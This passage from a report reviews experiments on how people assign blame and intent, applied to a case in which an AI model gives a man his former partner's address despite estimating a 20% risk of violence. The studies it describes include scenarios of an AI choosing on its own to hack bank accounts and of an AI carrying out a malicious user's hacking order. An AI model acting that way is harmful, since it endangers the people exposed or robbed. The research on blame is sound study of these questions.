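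Some studies had suggested that people call a bad side effect intentional even when the agent did not want it. If blame can distort judgements of intent, jurors angry about the address might decide that the clerk had meant the woman to be hurt, whatever the clerk had hoped. Guglielmo and Malle challenged the earlier studies' conclusion in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010). The first four of their six studies indicated that people judge intention more systematically than the earlier results implied.

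### The effect of the outcome

Whether the man goes to his former partner's house would probably affect how much people blame the assistant. In Cushman's study, the outcome affected blame ratings about two-thirds as much as the agent's belief did, and more than the agent's desire did. It had little effect on how wrong people thought the action was. Wrongness ratings are therefore in one respect the better guide to how culpable an agent is given its state of mind, although the blame question asks about blame, which is the subject of this report.

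A bad outcome can also change what people think the agent had in mind. Kupfer et al. (2026) call this backwards inference in *Mental states*, a review of this research. After an assault, someone might reason that the assistant must have seen it coming, and so not believe it had put the chance at only 20%. That mistake would be harder to make if the assistant had written down its estimate before answering.

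The outcome may also make the agent look careless. Nobes et al. (2023) point out that most researchers vary only intention and outcome, though negligence also influences moral judgement. If readers learn of the burn but not how carefully Jenny checked, they may assume that she didn't check at all.

### A human, a company and a robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people judge a machine by the same standards. In their story, "Jarvis" spreads a fertiliser on a potato farm and pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Then either a dry season made many local people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Each of the 513 American participants read one of the twelve versions.

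Knowledge again had the largest effect, accounting for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors did not explain, compared with about 4% for the type of agent. Participants were as willing to say the robot knew about the pollution as to say the employee did. When Stuart and Kneer also offered more cautious wording, such as "had information", participants did not prefer it for the robot. These results do not show whether a machine can really know something.

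Participants also inferred desire from knowledge. They agreed more that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water when he had known about the pollution, though even then their average rating was below the midpoint of the scale. An expressed hope could block this inference by showing that the agent did not want the harm. But most participants already doubted that Jarvis wanted it, so there may be little to correct.

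Stuart and Kneer, unlike Cushman, did not vary what the agent wanted. They explain that in most situations it makes no sense for an agent to do something knowingly while wanting it not to happen. That reasoning fits spreading a fertiliser that is bound to pollute, but not the running case, in which the assistant thinks violence is unlikely and another person will decide whether it occurs.

People usually blame a human more when things turn out badly, but participants in this study blamed the robot less when local people fell ill than when nobody did. The difference was small, and it was statistically significant only when the robot had known about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real harm may prompt people to look for a responsible human behind the machine. If so, an assault could shift attention from the assistant to its developer, even if people's view of the assistant's hope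 stayed the same.

### When the user has the harmful aim

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports experiments in which a user and an AI system both contribute to a crime. In the first, a man asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Fifty participants rated how much each was to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78.4 and the user 45.

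A later experiment reversed who had the harmful aim. In one condition, with about 54 participants, a malicious user told the AI to get money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank, and the AI did. The user's average rating rose to 86.7, and the AI's was 47.4. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and a person carried out the hack.

| Who chose the crime, and who carried it out | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
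|---|---|---|
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 78.4 | 45.0 |
| The user orders a hack, and the AI carries it out | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The AI orders a hack, and a person carries it out | 57.2 | 86.5 |
| The AI asks for money, and a person chooses to hack | 25.3 | 93.8 |

A user's criminal aim greatly reduced the blame people gave the AI but did not eliminate it. Participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame between the user and the AI, and when the user was malicious, the two averages added up to 134. People can evidently hold a user almost completely to blame and still think the AI deserves a good deal of blame for going along with him.

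Participants also blamed an AI less than a person in its place, contrary to the assumption that the two deserve the same blame. An AI that hacked a bank on a human's orders received a rating of about 47, whereas a human who did so on an AI's orders received about 87. Carro and Lagnado think that participants saw the AI as less free to depart from its instructions. A defender of the assistant could use this to argue for leniency, but the argument would rest on the assistant's limited freedom, so it would apply equally to an assistant that did not hope the user would refrain from acting.

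In all the versions with a malicious user, the AI commits the crime itself. In the running case it only supplies an address, and the man still has to decide what to do. The story in the last row of the table is closer in that respect, because the AI makes an innocent-sounding contribution and a person freely chooses the crime. The AI's blame was lowest there, at about 25. But nothing in that story suggests that the AI had noticed a danger, so people would probably put more blame on an assistant that had just estimated a 20% chance of violence.

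Another experiment added the developer. In the version with the malicious user, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both. This suggests that a company would avoid little public blame by skipping tests, though the user's conduct also differed between the two versions and may have affected the result. Adding the developer reduced the blame participants gave the user but left their judgements of the AI largely unchanged.

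### When jurors cannot blame the AI

A court can't order an AI system to pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the blame people would like to give it. In their experiment, 199 American participants with at least a bachelor's degree acted as jurors in civil cases. Each judged two of four cases involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

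The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in roughly 40% of the judgements about the manuscript and 37% of those about the lost data, where the company's conduct had contributed to the harm. The figures were about 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan, where the company's conduct had not contributed. People who attributed more planning or feeling to the AI systems they use were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the story. This gives some reason to doubt that a hopeful sentence, which makes a system sound more like a person, would change whether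 people blame it.

Suppose a juror first assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the company answered for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, removing the AI from the allocation would raise the company's share to 55% and leave the others unchanged. One participant with exactly these figures did this. Another scaled up all three remaining shares, to 12%, 47% and 41%. A third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company received less fault than when the AI was included.

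Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 judgements. In 71 of these (73%), they then moved some of that fault to the victim, the user or both instead of the company. Many of those participants had raised everyone else's share in proportion, as the second juror did. After Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that, participants still moved extra fault to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

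The cases concerned unintentional wrongs, and several of the victims had been careless, so the result may not apply to an assault. Jurors would probably give a violent man most of the blame that they could not give to the assistant, but they might give some to the woman. A juror might say that she should have kept her new address off the internet, or warned her friends not to pass it on. Under some American rules that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a victim who bears half the fault recovers nothing, and in a few places any fault bars her claim.

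### An experiment on expressed hope

None of these experiments included an AI that says it hopes a user will refrain from harm. The results give reasons to expect that such a statement would have a small effect on blame, but they don't show the effect's size or even its direction.

In a suitable experiment, each participant would read one version of the running case. In one, the assistant writes in its reasoning trace that it hopes he won't hurt her. In another, it writes that what he does is not its concern, and in a third it mentions no attitude. Comparing hope with silence would show whether people blame the assistant less for hoping, and comparing silence with indifference would show whether they assume indifference when they are told nothing about its attitude.

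Half of the participants should not see the 20% estimate. Without it, "I hope he doesn't hurt her" may be the only sign that the assistant noticed the danger, so the sentence could increase blame. The increase could be large, because belief affected blame about twice as much as desire in Cushman's figures. Participants who see the estimate already know that the assistant was aware of the risk, so the hope could affect their blame only through what it shows about the assistant's attitude.

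Participants should rate blame and wrongness separately and estimate how likely the assistant thought an attack was. If readers of the hopeful version gave a lower estimate, they would have mistaken the hope for confidence, and that mistake might explain any reduction in blame. Another version could replace the hope with well-founded trust by mentioning the man's talk with his brother and the agreement to post her belongings. This version would show whether people, like German courts, distinguish trust from hope.

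Repeating the stories with a clerk in place of the AI assistant would show whether people credit a human's hope more than a machine's. The main study should not reveal what the man does later, and a second study should test how an attack by him affects blame.

The study would need a larger sample than most of the experiments above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, it would need about 390 people for each attitude, or nearly 1,200 for all three. Testing whether an effect of that size differs between the clerk and the assistant would take about four times as many people. The researchers should also decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter in practice, because a small study that found no difference could not show that hope doesn't matter.

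### What popular judgements can establish

Even a large, careful experiment would show only how people assign blame. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that people's willingness to blame machines does not settle whether machines can deserve blame, but they give two practical reasons to study it. If blaming machines becomes common, the practice will matter morally and legally even if it is mistaken. Designers also need to know how people will react to what they build.

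Some patterns in the ratings are hard to defend as views about what an agent deserves. In another of Cushman's experiments, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time but then picks up a different hot piece and gets burned. When Jenny had tried to burn her partner, people blamed her less in this version than when the partner escaped unhurt, although her aim and belief were the same in both. Suppose the assistant gives the man an out-of-date address, and he finds his former partner through friends and attacks her. If people follow the same pattern, they will blame the assistant less than if he had stayed at home. Yet an attack that the assistant did not help with does not seem to make its conduct any better.

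Popular judgement can still challenge theories of blame. Cushman's participants gave a little blame even to agents who had neither wanted nor foreseen the harm. Philosophers who hold that only conscious risk-taking is culpable need to explain this result, though they can reply that the participants were reacting to the injury. The ratings can't settle Duff's dispute with Alexander and Ferzan over whether attitude matters, because each side could say that people who disagreed with it were mistaken.

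If jurors tend to shift an assistant's share of the blame onto the woman it endangered, a judge has a reason to instruct them more carefully, because that tendency is not evidence that she was at fault.
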